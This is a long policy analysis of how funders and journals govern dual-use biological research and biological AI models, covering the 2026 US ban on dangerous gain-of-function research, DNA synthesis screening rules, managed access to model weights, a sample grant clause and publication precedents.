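Work counts as DGOF or potential DGOF research only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as the uncontrolled spread of a disease or serious losses to agriculture. The policy also covers information hazards, so reviewers can consider how others might use the results as well as what might escape from the laboratory.

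Whether research is banned or reviewable depends mostly on how likely it is to produce a listed outcome. It is reviewable, as "potential" DGOF research, if experts would generally expect such an outcome with a non-trivial probability. It is banned, as DGOF research, if the risk is "substantial". The policy doesn't define the threshold between the two. Applicants with reviewable work must submit a risk mitigation plan showing how the team will avoid doing DGOF research. Confusingly, the definition of that plan also says it must not be a way to allow potential DGOF research, even though the policy lets agencies fund such research after review.

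The health department's preparedness office (ASPR) calls the policy "a single, clear standard" in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. But even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that its wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

### Attestations, audits and penalties

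Under the policy, every lead researcher who applies for federal life-science funding must attest in writing whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) or potential DGOF research. The university must attest that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the researcher's answer is correct. A designated university official also certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful.

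If the researcher thinks the work may qualify, a university committee helps prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits before the proposal goes to the agency. The agency checks the attestations and looks for risky projects that applicants did not identify. If the agency is still considering funding a potential DGOF project, the researcher and the committee prepare a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan. These go to a new independent review body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days where practicable. The policy provides for a 30-day review for emergencies and work critical to national security.

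The review body makes a recommendation and the funding agency decides, as under the 2017 framework. The term "third-party" may be misleading, because federal agencies set up the body and its members include government officials. Members must have no conflicts of interest, and the body must publish their names and report on its recommendations each year. It is therefore more independent of the funding agency than of the government as a whole.

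After the award, researchers must follow the approved plan, and the university committee must review it at least once a year. If a project turns out to meet the definition of DGOF research, the lead researcher must stop work immediately and notify the university and the agency within 24 hours.

An applicant who answers "no" avoids most of this process, so the process depends heavily on that answer being honest and well informed. The review body may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit very few and still comply. At least three-quarters would go unaudited each year, though the agency would still have reviewed those on proposals it was considering for funding.

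The penalties are heavier than under the 2012 policy. For a violation, the government may immediately revoke current funding and bar the researcher or institution from federal life-science money for up to five years. It may also treat a researcher's violation as the employer's. A researcher can incur these penalties by deliberately signing a false negative attestation, or by failing, even through an error of judgement, to recognise and report DGOF research that emerges unexpectedly.

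Every award must also state that compliance with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the federal government. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses plus penalties, and a whistleblower can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money. The government normally has to show that a false statement could have influenced payment, and the new award term makes that easier to argue. But the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government can't make a requirement material simply by calling it a condition of payment. The law also covers only knowing falsehoods, including reckless ones, so an honest mistake should not make a university liable.

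Privately funded research is mostly outside the ban. Universities that receive federal life-science money must look for actual or potential DGOF work funded by others and report it to their main federal funder every year. The policy only urges institutions without federal money to adopt similar checks, though it warns that not doing so may affect their eligibility later. A footnote acknowledges that a ban covering everyone would need legislation.

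### Why purely computational research is outside the ban

The policy's ordinary rules apply if a proposal includes plans to make or modify a biological agent from a computer design and doing so would be DGOF or potential DGOF research. The policy does not ban purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, "unless it involves an entity of concern".

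The rules therefore depend on whether the researchers plan to make what they design. Suppose a university team wants to train a model that could propose more transmissible versions of a virus. If the proposal includes testing those versions in a laboratory, the team needs a review and may face a ban. If the team only trains the model on existing data and publishes the weights, without any laboratory work on viruses, the policy doesn't prohibit the project. Someone else could then download the model and use private money to make the viruses it proposes.

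The exception for entities of concern depends on who does the work and where, not on how dangerous the model is. Federal money can't pay for any life-science research in a country of concern, so a team could not use it to train even a harmless protein model there, but could use it to train a much more dangerous model in the United States.

The policy defines life-science research to include bioinformatics and requires everyone who applies for federal life-science funds to make the written determination. A model developer who applies for these funds would therefore still seem to have to sign an attestation, even if the answer is clearly "no". Agencies could add a question about the model's capabilities at that step, but the policy doesn't require them to.

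OSTP must also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group has no stated power over grants. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy alludes to the risks of AI but does not call for a ban on its use in hazardous biological projects.

NIH's proposed replacement for its older biosafety rules, set out in *Request for Comment* (2026), would become a term of every NIH award and cover privately funded work at any institution that receives NIH money. But it would apply only to research with biohazards "in laboratory settings", so it would also leave out model training.

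### What the policy asks of journals and authors

The July 2026 policy makes suggestions to journals but sets no requirements for them. It suggests that publication outlets "should consider establishing review procedures for potential DGOF research" and that editors could give such manuscripts stricter review than usual. The government has little direct power over journals because they don't receive the grants.

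If a journal asks authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, federal grant rules require funded authors to describe their precautions, say whether the university committee has reviewed the work, and disclose any steps the funder required to reduce information risks. A risk mitigation plan can also require a team to alert the publisher before submitting the manuscript. The authors' answers would give editors a record of checks made at the funding stage, but editors would still decide whether to ask and how to use the answers.

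This link is weak for AI developers, who would have little to report because a purely computational project usually has no risk mitigation plan or committee review.

### How much of the 2026 policy is in force

NIH already bars new funding for DGOF research because the 2025 executive order remains in effect. Projects that NIH identified as possible DGOF research under that order also remain paused. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* says the pause will last until the agency sets its own requirements.

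Most of the system for reviewing projects and enforcing the rules was due later. Counting from July 20, agencies had until October 18, 2026, to create the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance to universities, although another passage of the policy allows 180 days for agency guidance. The list of entities of concern was also due on November 17. Universities have until January 16, 2027, to set up their committees and designate an official, and agencies should have the new terms in every award by then.

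NIH seems to have missed the November date. On November 24, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of changes to research rules, still had the policy on its watchlist of future changes and had no NIH guidance for it. The list was current enough to include NIH guidance from November 13 on a different grant condition, which will require researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy.

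The delay affects some researchers more than others. A team with a paused project can't resume until NIH sets its requirements, and the policy also keeps the wider suspension in place until the review mechanisms exist. A university that expects to answer "no" on every application can largely carry on as before. In *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*, the law firm Butler Snow advised institutions not to wait for the guidance, because they will have to evaluate all their life-science research and change how they manage proposals and awards.

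### How British and European funders handle misuse

Three large British funders acted before the US government did. In 2005 the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the Medical Research Council (MRC) and Wellcome, a medical charity, issued a joint policy on the misuse of research they fund. They added a question to their application forms asking applicants to consider whether their work could be misused, and they told referees and funding committees to raise any concerns. Review therefore starts with the judgement of an applicant, referee or committee rather than with a list of agents. A funder can ask for changes or refuse the grant, but the joint policy has no equivalent of the American five-year bar.

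The European Union also asks applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, to complete a self-assessment that covers possible misuse of their results. The European Commission can have experts examine projects that raise concerns, then write requirements into the grant agreement, such as limits on who may see certain results or the appointment of an independent adviser. These requirements are contractual, so the Commission can reduce or end the grant if the researchers break them.

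Neither question depends on whether the team handles a pathogen, so a proposal to train a biological AI model could lead to a review in Britain or the EU even though the American ban would not cover it. But both systems rely heavily on applicants to recognise the risk, and an applicant who has never thought of software as a biological hazard may answer "no".

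## The case for conditions on grants

A funder sees a proposal for a biological AI model before anyone has trained it, so changing the model's data, purpose or release plan requires little more than rewriting a few pages. If a journal asked for the same changes two years later, the researchers would have to retrain a finished model.

Jones, DeMenno and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States designed a method for managing dual-use risk at the funding stage because the academic and scientific community had identified that stage as the right place to intervene. Their method balances risks and benefits across a funder's portfolio. A journal editor judges one paper at a time, but a funder can compare a risky project with a safer way of answering the same question and fund the safer one.

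A grant agreement is a contract that runs for years, so the funder can leave part of its judgement of a model until after training. It can require the team to test the trained model and base the terms of release on the result. This addresses the main objection to judging a model at the proposal stage, which is that reviewers have nothing to test.

A funder can also pay for the safety steps it requires. Testing a model, hosting it and checking who uses it take staff time and computing power that few university laboratories have to spare. If the grant covers those costs, the laboratory has less reason to avoid the work.

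Few funders use this leverage. According to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, most do not conduct rigorous biosecurity reviews, and private funders such as philanthropies and investors often have few or no safeguards.

### The Bio Funders Compact

NTI set up the Compact to change this. It launched the pledge with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development, at a conference in Sydney in June 2024. Funders that sign NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) commit to:

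- review biosecurity and biosafety risks before they fund a project;
- check afterwards whether the researchers they fund follow good practice;
- write their own plan for fulfilling the pledge;
- put a named person or team in charge of the reviews;
- share what works with other funders.

The Compact has no penalties of its own and binds researchers only when a signatory writes terms into its own grant agreements. Under the suggested terms, researchers would report accidents and near misses, tell the funder about changes that create new risks, and let the funder review data and publications before disclosure. The funder could inspect laboratories, set aside part of each grant for safety work, and suspend or end a grant after a major violation.

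The suggested review covers computational proposals only if they could do harm once someone turns a digital design into biological material. A project that trains a model and publishes the weights without making any biological material might fall outside that wording, much as it falls outside the US ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. But the wording is only an example, and a signatory can still review such projects.

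The Compact's founding signatories were CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic fund for biosecurity. More than two years later, NTI lists only those three. Several larger funders have shown interest without signing. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, the Kavli Foundation and Open Philanthropy were among the funders at a forum NTI held in October 2024. No government research agency has signed, so the Compact probably reaches only a small share of the money behind academic biology.

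The signatories have made more progress on procedure than on membership. NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* (2026) gives funders a method for reviewing proposals. NTI's *Integrating Biosafety & Biosecurity into Funding Decisions* explains that a reviewer first screens each proposal quickly for signs of elevated risk. Only proposals that might involve agents or methods capable of causing large-scale harm go on to a detailed assessment, so most applicants should notice little delay.

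CEPI has gone furthest in turning the pledge into terms for researchers. *Strengthening biosecurity and biosafety oversight*, by Shallcross and Hebbeler, describes CEPI's first biosecurity policy, which sets expectations in nine areas. Researchers must assess whether their work could generate viruses with greater epidemic potential, protect sensitive data and buy synthetic DNA responsibly. CEPI planned to start with new awardees and to add the policy to its code for outside partners in mid-2026. The policy also asks awardees to promote the responsible development of emerging technologies, which would include AI models, but this duty is much vaguer than the one on buying DNA.

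### How managed access would work, and who would pay

Carter and Butchello's managed-access framework could give a funder more specific terms. Its four risk levels depend first on what harm someone could do with a tool. It sorts tools into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and gives examples of misuse for each. A developer judges how far the tool could contribute to that misuse, then considers whether other features justify a higher level. A tool is riskier if its developers trained or validated it with new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many kinds of organism.

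Carter and Butchello present this simpler method as a substitute for a full risk assessment, which would also consider who might misuse the tool and whether they would succeed. A full assessment requires expertise in how people develop biological weapons, which most academic developers lack access to. Under the simpler method, developers in effect assess their own models, but a funder could have its own reviewer check the results.

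The level determines how carefully the developer checks each user, and each level adds to the checks below it. To establish basic legitimacy, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and looks for an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. A user who must also show a reason for access might have a video call or present government identification, and the developer would look for publications or other links to the scientific community. For the most restricted access, the developer also checks the project, for example by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans. DNA suppliers are stricter with their riskiest orders and often ask for signed approval from a biosafety officer.

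The gene therapy laboratory described earlier would need to apply the second set of checks to anyone who wanted to download the weights of its level 3 model. If it hosted the model behind an API, the basic checks would be enough, and researchers without powerful computers could use the model. Hosting can therefore widen access and improve oversight, but it needs funding.

Developers who had tried or considered managed access told Carter and Butchello about cloud computing bills, legal fees for licences and staff time for checking users. The US national laboratories they interviewed were confident that they could absorb these costs, but smaller organisations struggled. A university group can avoid nearly all of them by posting its weights on a public repository, so managed access, the safer choice, is more expensive without outside funding. Carter and Butchello therefore ask funders to offer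 free or cheap hosting to developers who follow managed-access procedures, and to pay for new platforms where none exist. NTI's slides for a National Academies workshop, *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* (2025), list the National Science Foundation and NIH as agencies that should support such platforms.

A funder has another advantage as a host because it already knows many of the likely users. A platform for its own grantees could use their grants as evidence of legitimacy. This risks favouring people who are already well funded. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried that checks on legitimacy disadvantage newer and poorer institutions, particularly in the Global South. A platform run by the US government might also put off foreign users, and one interviewee said that some scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or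 intimidation.

Paying for hosting would not change how little credit universities give researchers for restricting access. A University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion and tenure committees makes this point in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). The committees reward publications, open code and open weights, and it took years to persuade them to value open software. Most still would not see a managed release as a meaningful contribution. The academic also worries about the cost of maintaining a hosted service long after the research ends.

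Funders don't control promotion committees, but when they judge a grant applicant's record, they could count a well-run managed release as a research output, just as they might count open software. They would also have to change some of their own rules. Carter and Butchello note that many funders require grantees to make data and tools openly available, so a laboratory could receive instructions both to share its model and to restrict it.

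### DNA purchasing rules as a precedent

Synthetic DNA provides the closest working example of a grant condition that changes what people outside the grant do. Laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, and a supplier that screens orders checks both the sequence and the customer. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), Epstein, Williams and Sharkey trace the practice to the mid-2000s, when private groups developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

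In April 2024 the White House made this voluntary practice a condition of funding. Recipients of federal life-science money had to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework summarised in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The duty fell on the buyer, so the government did not need new powers over the seller. California had tried something similar on a smaller scale in 2022, when a state law required California State University to develop guidance on buying from suppliers that guard against misuse, according to the Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*.

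A supplier that doesn't screen its orders can keep selling, but not to customers whose grants require them to buy from suppliers that do. Suppose half of its sales go to federally funded laboratories. It would have to start screening or lose those sales. Once it has the software and trained staff, it may find it simpler to screen all its orders than to run two systems. Private customers would then be screened too, even though no grant condition requires it. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that similar pressure could spread screening to other countries, because foreign companies also want access to the American market.

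Suppliers responded to the federal funding condition by publicly declaring compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* acknowledges that federally funded researchers must buy from compliant companies and declares that the company complies. Bio-Synthesis published a similar declaration and acknowledged that funded buyers and agencies would rely on it. These statements show that sellers wanted to keep their federally funded customers, but they don't show how many companies improved their screening, since some may already have met the standard and nobody had to test their claims.

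The framework also had little time to work. Buyers were due to start checking their suppliers on April 26, 2025, according to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it, and the replacement took 18 months. Such interruptions weaken the incentive, because a supplier will invest in screening only if it expects the rule to last. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned of this "policy whiplash" in its 2025 recommendations to the White House.

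The new policy, issued on November 5, 2026, keeps the duty on buyers and tightens the checks on sellers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to federal authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own declarations, but the health department will now maintain a public list of approved suppliers. Buyers who break the rule face much the same penalties as under the July 2026 policy on risky research. The requirements take full effect in October 2027.

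*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s coverage, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he also pointed out that NIST has a great deal to do in a short time and no assurance of funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but found some of its key terms vague.

Screening appears to be worth its cost. Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely the analysts think an attack is.

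Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, describe the policy as a big step towards Sentinel Bio's goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. They concede that advances in AI and DNA assembly have made current screening less reliable on its own, and say they would shift their efforts elsewhere if screening stopped working well enough.

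The duty on federally funded buyers cannot cover the whole market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to bear the cost of complying. The policy also doesn't regulate AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of biological design tools.

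A funder could still use this mechanism by requiring grantees to release higher-risk models only through platforms that meet a published standard, which would give platforms a reason to add user checks. The pressure would be weaker than it is on DNA suppliers. Laboratories pay a supplier for every order, but they usually upload models to public repositories for free, so a repository would lose little if they went elsewhere. The funder would have to provide the revenue itself, which is another reason to pay for hosting.

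### What a false attestation might cost

Whether a condition works also depends on what researchers expect to happen if they break it. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a funder asks the head of a laboratory to attest that a model has no capabilities of concern, and the head signs knowing that this is false. If the funder finds out, the laboratory loses $2.5 million in future grants, or $500,000 a year for five years. The chance of an audit is 25%, the most that the July 2026 policy would allow, and an audit has a 50% chance of detecting the lie.

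Expected loss = $2,500,000 × 0.25 × 0.50 = $312,500

A researcher who cared only about money would comply if compliance cost less than the expected penalty for breaking the conditions. Spending $50,000 to test the model and complete the paperwork would be much cheaper than lying, but lying would be cheaper if an honest answer led to a year's delay that cost $400,000. The result also depends heavily on how well the conditions are enforced.

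| Chance of an audit | Chance that an audit detects the lie | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | $312,500 |
| 5% | 50% | $62,500 |
| 25% | 10% | $62,500 |
| 5% | 10% | $12,500 |

Even a $50,000 compliance cost is four times the expected penalty under the weakest enforcement in the table. The funder could audit more often or pay most of the compliance cost. If it paid $45,000, the researcher would pay only $5,000, and honest compliance would again cost the researcher less than the expected penalty, even with weak audits.

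A colleague could also report the lie. A 10% chance of this, independent of audits, would raise the overall chance of detection in the first row from 12.5% to 21.25%, and the expected loss to $531,250. The university has even more at stake, because the government can count one researcher's violation against the whole institution. For a university that receives $100 million a year in federal life-science money, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a full five-year ban is an expected loss of $500,000. Administrators may therefore want stricter checks than the researcher does.

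Few scientists would do this calculation before signing a form, and many would tell the truth even without a penalty. The calculation is most useful for comparing sets of rules.

### How penalties can discourage researchers from looking

The example assumes that the researcher knows the model is dangerous. A researcher who has never tested it can sign the same attestation in good faith. Heavy penalties can give researchers more reason not to test, because once a test has found a dangerous capability, they must either accept delay and restrictions or lie, and the laboratory's own records could expose the lie.

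Suppose that testing costs $40,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a danger that leads to $400,000 of delay. The expected cost of testing is $80,000. If the researcher doesn't test, the model is just as likely to be dangerous, but there may be only a 5% chance that somebody else discovers the danger and the funder treats it as a violation. With a penalty of $2.5 million, the expected cost of not testing is 10% × 5% × $2.5 million, or $12,500. Doubling the penalty would raise that only to $25,000, so the researcher would still do better not to test.

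The July 2026 policy tries to close this gap for laboratory work by also penalising researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous research. But it is hard to prove that someone should have recognised a danger if nobody ran a test. Such a broad threat may also lead cautious researchers to abandon useful projects that only look risky. This is an inference from incentives, and researchers may behave differently.

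A better-designed condition would require the test itself. A funder can easily see when a test report is missing, so it can penalise almost every omission, and a modest penalty is enough. Suppose the funder pays for the test and half the cost of any delay, and withholds a final payment of $100,000 until the report arrives. The laboratory's expected cost of testing falls to $20,000, while skipping the test costs it at least $100,000. The funder would still need to specify the test and have someone other than the laboratory check the results, or a laboratory could choose a test that was unlikely to find anything.

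### A sample clause for a biological AI model

The draft below applies these ideas to a $1 million grant, such as one for the gene therapy model. It combines terms the Compact suggests with Carter and Butchello's risk levels and has all four parts of a condition. The amounts and deadlines are illustrative.

The grant condition on releasing biological AI models applies to any model that the funder's initial review places at risk level 3 or 4, and to any other model that reaches level 3 during the project. The recipient must tell the funder within 14 days of any change in data, design or purpose that could raise a model's level. Before giving the model's weights or unpublished training data to anyone outside the project team, the recipient must test the model by the methods in Schedule A. The recipient may then release it only by the route that Schedule B sets for its risk level. The funder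 must appoint and pay a reviewer who has no stake in the project. The recipient must give the reviewer the full test results, a description of the training data and a release plan; a signed statement alone is not enough. The reviewer must accept the evidence or explain what is missing within 30 days, and if the reviewer misses this deadline, the funder must decide within a further 14 days. After a managed release, the recipient must report each year how many users it approved and refused, and why. The funder must pay for the tests and for five years of hosting, in yearly instalments. Where the condition restricts the release of data, code or weights, it overrides any term of the award that requires open sharing. The funder must withhold the final 10% of the award until the reviewer accepts the evidence. If the recipient releases a model in breach of the condition, the funder may end the award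 and refuse the lead researcher new awards for up to three years. The funder must not penalise the recipient for any test result that the recipient reports within 14 days.

The duty applies before any outside release, so a team could not avoid it by posting the weights with a preprint. The protection for reported results is meant to remove the reason to avoid testing, although a bad result could still restrict the release. The deadlines prevent an unresponsive reviewer from delaying the laboratory indefinitely.

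The threshold in the first paragraph is a compromise. A general model such as Evo 2 might count as level 2 and fall outside the clause. A funder could lower the threshold to include such models, but it would then have to pay for many more reviews, mostly of models that pose little risk.

Paying for hosting in yearly instalments gives the funder some leverage after the research grant ends, since it can stop paying if the laboratory stops checking users. After the five years, the laboratory will have to find new money, move the model to another host or shut the service down. It may also be tempted to save money by releasing the weights openly, so the funder should settle who will look after the model next before making the award.

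## The case for conditions on publication

A grant condition binds only researchers who take the funder's money. A journal can set terms for anyone who wants to publish in it, including a company, a privately funded team or a laboratory in a country whose funders never ask about misuse. The HKU5 study in *Cell*, for example, came from a mainly Chinese team that American grant rules were unlikely to cover.

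Journals can also give researchers publication credit, which funders can't. University promotion committees may see little merit in a managed release, but they do reward a paper in *Science* or *Nature*. Researchers who restrict access to their model still get the usual credit if a leading journal publishes their paper.

Authors who know about a publication condition in advance can meet it before they submit. This is the reply to the main objection, that a journal acts too late. If a laboratory knows it will need proof of an outside safety review to publish a paper on its model in two years, it has a reason to arrange the review before it releases the weights. The editor then only has to check that the review took place.

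At the National Academies' workshop on computer-based biology on April 3 and 4, 2025, editors and publishers disagreed about their role. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press said that journals can and should be gatekeepers for information that should not circulate widely. Valda Vinson of *Science*, who co-chaired the planning committee, called journals the last step and wanted risk assessment and access controls to come earlier. A journal that required proof of an earlier risk assessment would partly satisfy both.

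### The GenBank precedent

According to the National Academies, many workshop participants wanted oversight based on systems that researchers already know. They mentioned the boards that approve research on human subjects and the journals' rule that researchers deposit sequences in GenBank.

Anderson's *Genome Database Booms As Journals Take The Hard Line* describes how journals began requiring authors to submit sequence data to a public database. Scientists were publishing sequences faster than the databases could add them. Under an agreement with GenBank, nearly a dozen journals refused papers with sequence data unless the authors supplied an accession number, which proved that they had already submitted the data. Other journals strongly encouraged authors to submit it. Most journals now require submission, according to *How to submit data to GenBank*, a guide from NCBI, the US centre that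 runs the database.

The rule is easy to follow and enforce. An editor can check an accession number without understanding the gene. Authors need to deposit a sequence only once, because GenBank exchanges data every day with its partner databases in Europe and Japan. Since nearly a dozen journals acted together, an author who disliked the rule had fewer other journals to submit to.

Joint action would matter even more for biosecurity. Authors can take a rejected paper elsewhere, so one strict journal might lose papers to its rivals. If the leading journals in a field adopted the same condition, authors could avoid it only by publishing somewhere less prestigious.

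For a biological AI model, the equivalent of an accession number could be a reference number from an outside reviewer or from a managed-access host that holds the weights. But depositing a sequence takes little effort and makes the authors' work more useful to others, while a safety review can delay a paper and restrict what the authors release. An editor can look up whether a sequence is in GenBank, but deciding whether a model is safe enough to release takes judgement. Authors would therefore have more reason to resist a safety condition than they had to resist depositing sequences in GenBank.

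### A quick check for most papers

Journals can't give every computational paper a full security review, and few papers need one. Several workshop sessions discussed a tiered system in which most research would pass quickly and a "yes" to a few key questions would lead to deeper review. The example questions were whether a model could increase virulence and whether it enables "de novo synthesis" (making biological material from scratch).

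A hypothetical example shows how much work this could save. Suppose a group of journals receives 1,000 papers on biological models in a year, and 50 have a "yes" answer to at least one question. An editor spends half an hour on each of the 50 and sends 10 to specialists, who spend 20 hours on each.

Total time = (50 × 0.5) + (10 × 20) = 225 hours

A full review of all 1,000 papers would take 20,000 hours. But if researchers wrongly answer "no" for three other risky papers, those papers pass with the harmless ones, however good the specialists are.

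The wording of the questions therefore matters. "Could someone misuse your model?" requires an author to think like an attacker, and the seminars and surveys described earlier suggest that few biologists have practised this. Authors already know the answer to a factual question such as "Did your training data include viruses that infect people?", and someone else can check their answer. Factual questions will flag many harmless papers, but an editor can clear most of those in minutes.

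Even honest answers on a short form would miss some risks, because papers that are harmless on their own may be dangerous together. One participant imagined a published study that explains how to get from A to B and a new manuscript that explains how to get from B to C. The editor would need to ask whether getting from A to C is dangerous. The form can't settle that, but journals could ask specialists to review lines of research periodically, as well as single papers.

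According to the National Academies, staff at Dryad, a repository for research data, check every submission for sensitive or private data. If they decide not to publish a dataset, they direct its authors to repositories with tighter access. Journals could do the same for models if suitable hosts existed.

### How sharing rules encourage authors to release weights

Many journals already have conditions that work against managed access. The Nature journals, for example, require authors to share data and code promptly as a condition of publication, and to declare any restrictions when they submit. These rules exist because other scientists need to be able to check a result, and a model that nobody outside the team can run is hard to check.

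Reviewers who want to reproduce an AI model's results usually need the weights as well as the code. An author with little time and no hosting budget can provide both most easily by uploading everything to a public repository. A journal can therefore push authors towards an irreversible release without deciding that the weights should be public.

The dispute over AlphaFold 3 shows how strong the pressure for openness can be. In May 2024 *Nature* published the paper with a description of the algorithm but without the code. Many scientists protested that they could not properly test the model or build on it. Google DeepMind released the code that November and, as described earlier, provided managed access to the weights, although it had both commercial and safety reasons to limit use.

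Journals could resolve the conflict by accepting managed access as a way to comply with their sharing rules. They already accept something similar for medical data, since no journal expects authors to post patients' identifiable records online. At the National Academies workshop, Sever suggested extending the principle for such data, "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", to computer-based biology.

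The exception would need limits, or companies could use biosecurity as an excuse to protect trade secrets. It could apply only to models that an independent reviewer has placed at level 3 or 4 of Carter and Butchello's scale. The authors would give peer reviewers full access before acceptance and say in the paper what they had restricted and why. Someone else should decide who gets access afterwards, because authors might be tempted to refuse their competitors. Refused applicants should be able to appeal.

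For most scientific purposes, this would preserve what the sharing rule is meant to protect. Peer reviewers could test the model, qualified researchers could repeat the work, and other readers could query the model through an API. Some readers could no longer inspect or adapt the weights, which is a real drawback.

Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said at the workshop that some products, such as a complete biological design system, are difficult to share in stages, and that once anyone has a copy, "it's out of your control". Hosting a model behind an API reduces that risk, so journals should probably prefer it for the most dangerous models and allow downloads only when a project can't be done any other way.

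Journals may soon need an exception to their data-sharing rules in any case. Scientific American reports that Bloomfield, who worked with Pannu on capabilities of concern, and his colleagues recommend tiered access to risky training data. Under such a system, authors who trained a model on restricted data could not post that data publicly, even if a journal required it.

Funders and hosts would have to make similar changes. Yassif told the workshop that managed access will work only if it aligns with journals' policies on dissemination. Otherwise, a laboratory could restrict a model as its funder instructed and then be unable to publish the paper.

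### How *Science* published restricted data and code

*Science* made such an exception on October 2, 2025, when it published a paper by a Microsoft-led team on the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The work could help suppliers improve their screening, but some of the data and code could also help someone evade it.

*Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that the editors rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce. This did not surprise Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a co-author, because the team wanted to prevent bad actors from replicating the work. The team could not satisfy the sharing rule by publishing everything, but the journal would not accept a paper that left out too much.

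The team's solution was to place the sensitive material with a third party, the nonprofit International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Horvitz describes the arrangement in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The team sorted its data and code into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Researchers who want access give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved applicants must sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality before they receive anything.

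In the bird flu dispute, the US advisory board had no channel for sharing sensitive details, and this system provides one. The committee vets readers, so *Science* doesn't have to. IBBIS is not a US federal agency, so American freedom of information law does not require it to release the files.

The team's plan also allows IBBIS to release material when the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS has to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and vetting in perpetuity. To Microsoft's knowledge, this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

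The case is good evidence that a journal can influence even a rich company. *Science* refused the first version of the paper and accepted it with a costly system for sharing the missing details. But the journal was pressing for more disclosure, and the authors wanted the restrictions. It is less clear what would happen if editors asked for restrictions that the authors opposed.

Few university laboratories could pay for a permanent endowment, so journals could not reasonably demand one from every author. Shared hosts would be cheaper. Journals could send restricted models and data to a few approved hosts that publishers and funders jointly support, just as most journals rely on GenBank and its partners instead of running their own databases. Each new paper would then add only the cost of storing its files and checking their users.

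### The paper on AI-designed viruses

On August 6, 2026, *Science* published *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026), in which a team from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported the first complete genomes designed by generative AI. These included the genomes of the 16 working bacterial viruses mentioned earlier. A mixture of these viruses overcame bacterial strains that had become resistant to the natural virus on which the team based its designs. Doctors might one day use such mixtures against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

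As its main precautions, the team chose a small, well-studied virus as its template and a harmless strain of *E. coli* as the host, and relied on the earlier decision to leave viruses that infect people out of the models' training data.

The authors disclosed a good deal in their paper, which describes the whole design process, from the choice of host to laboratory tests. They had also fine-tuned the models, meaning they trained them further on narrower data, using about 15,000 genomes from one family of bacterial viruses. *Microviridae SFT training datasets for Evo 1 and Evo 2* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) made these data freely available in September 2025, eleven months before the paper appeared in *Science*. According to Common Dreams, a news site, the authors also acknowledged the safety and security issues and urged other researchers to consult specialists in both.

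Microsoft's team limited what readers could obtain, while the Stanford and Arc team relied on limits to what its models had learned. The second approach fits a journal's sharing rules much more easily, because authors can publish their data without requiring readers to apply for it. But it depends on the missing knowledge staying out of the model.

In a commentary that *Science* published alongside the paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the exclusion of human viruses commendable but warned that further training could partly undo it, according to Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature*. They described both the difficulty of doing this and its likely effect as open questions.

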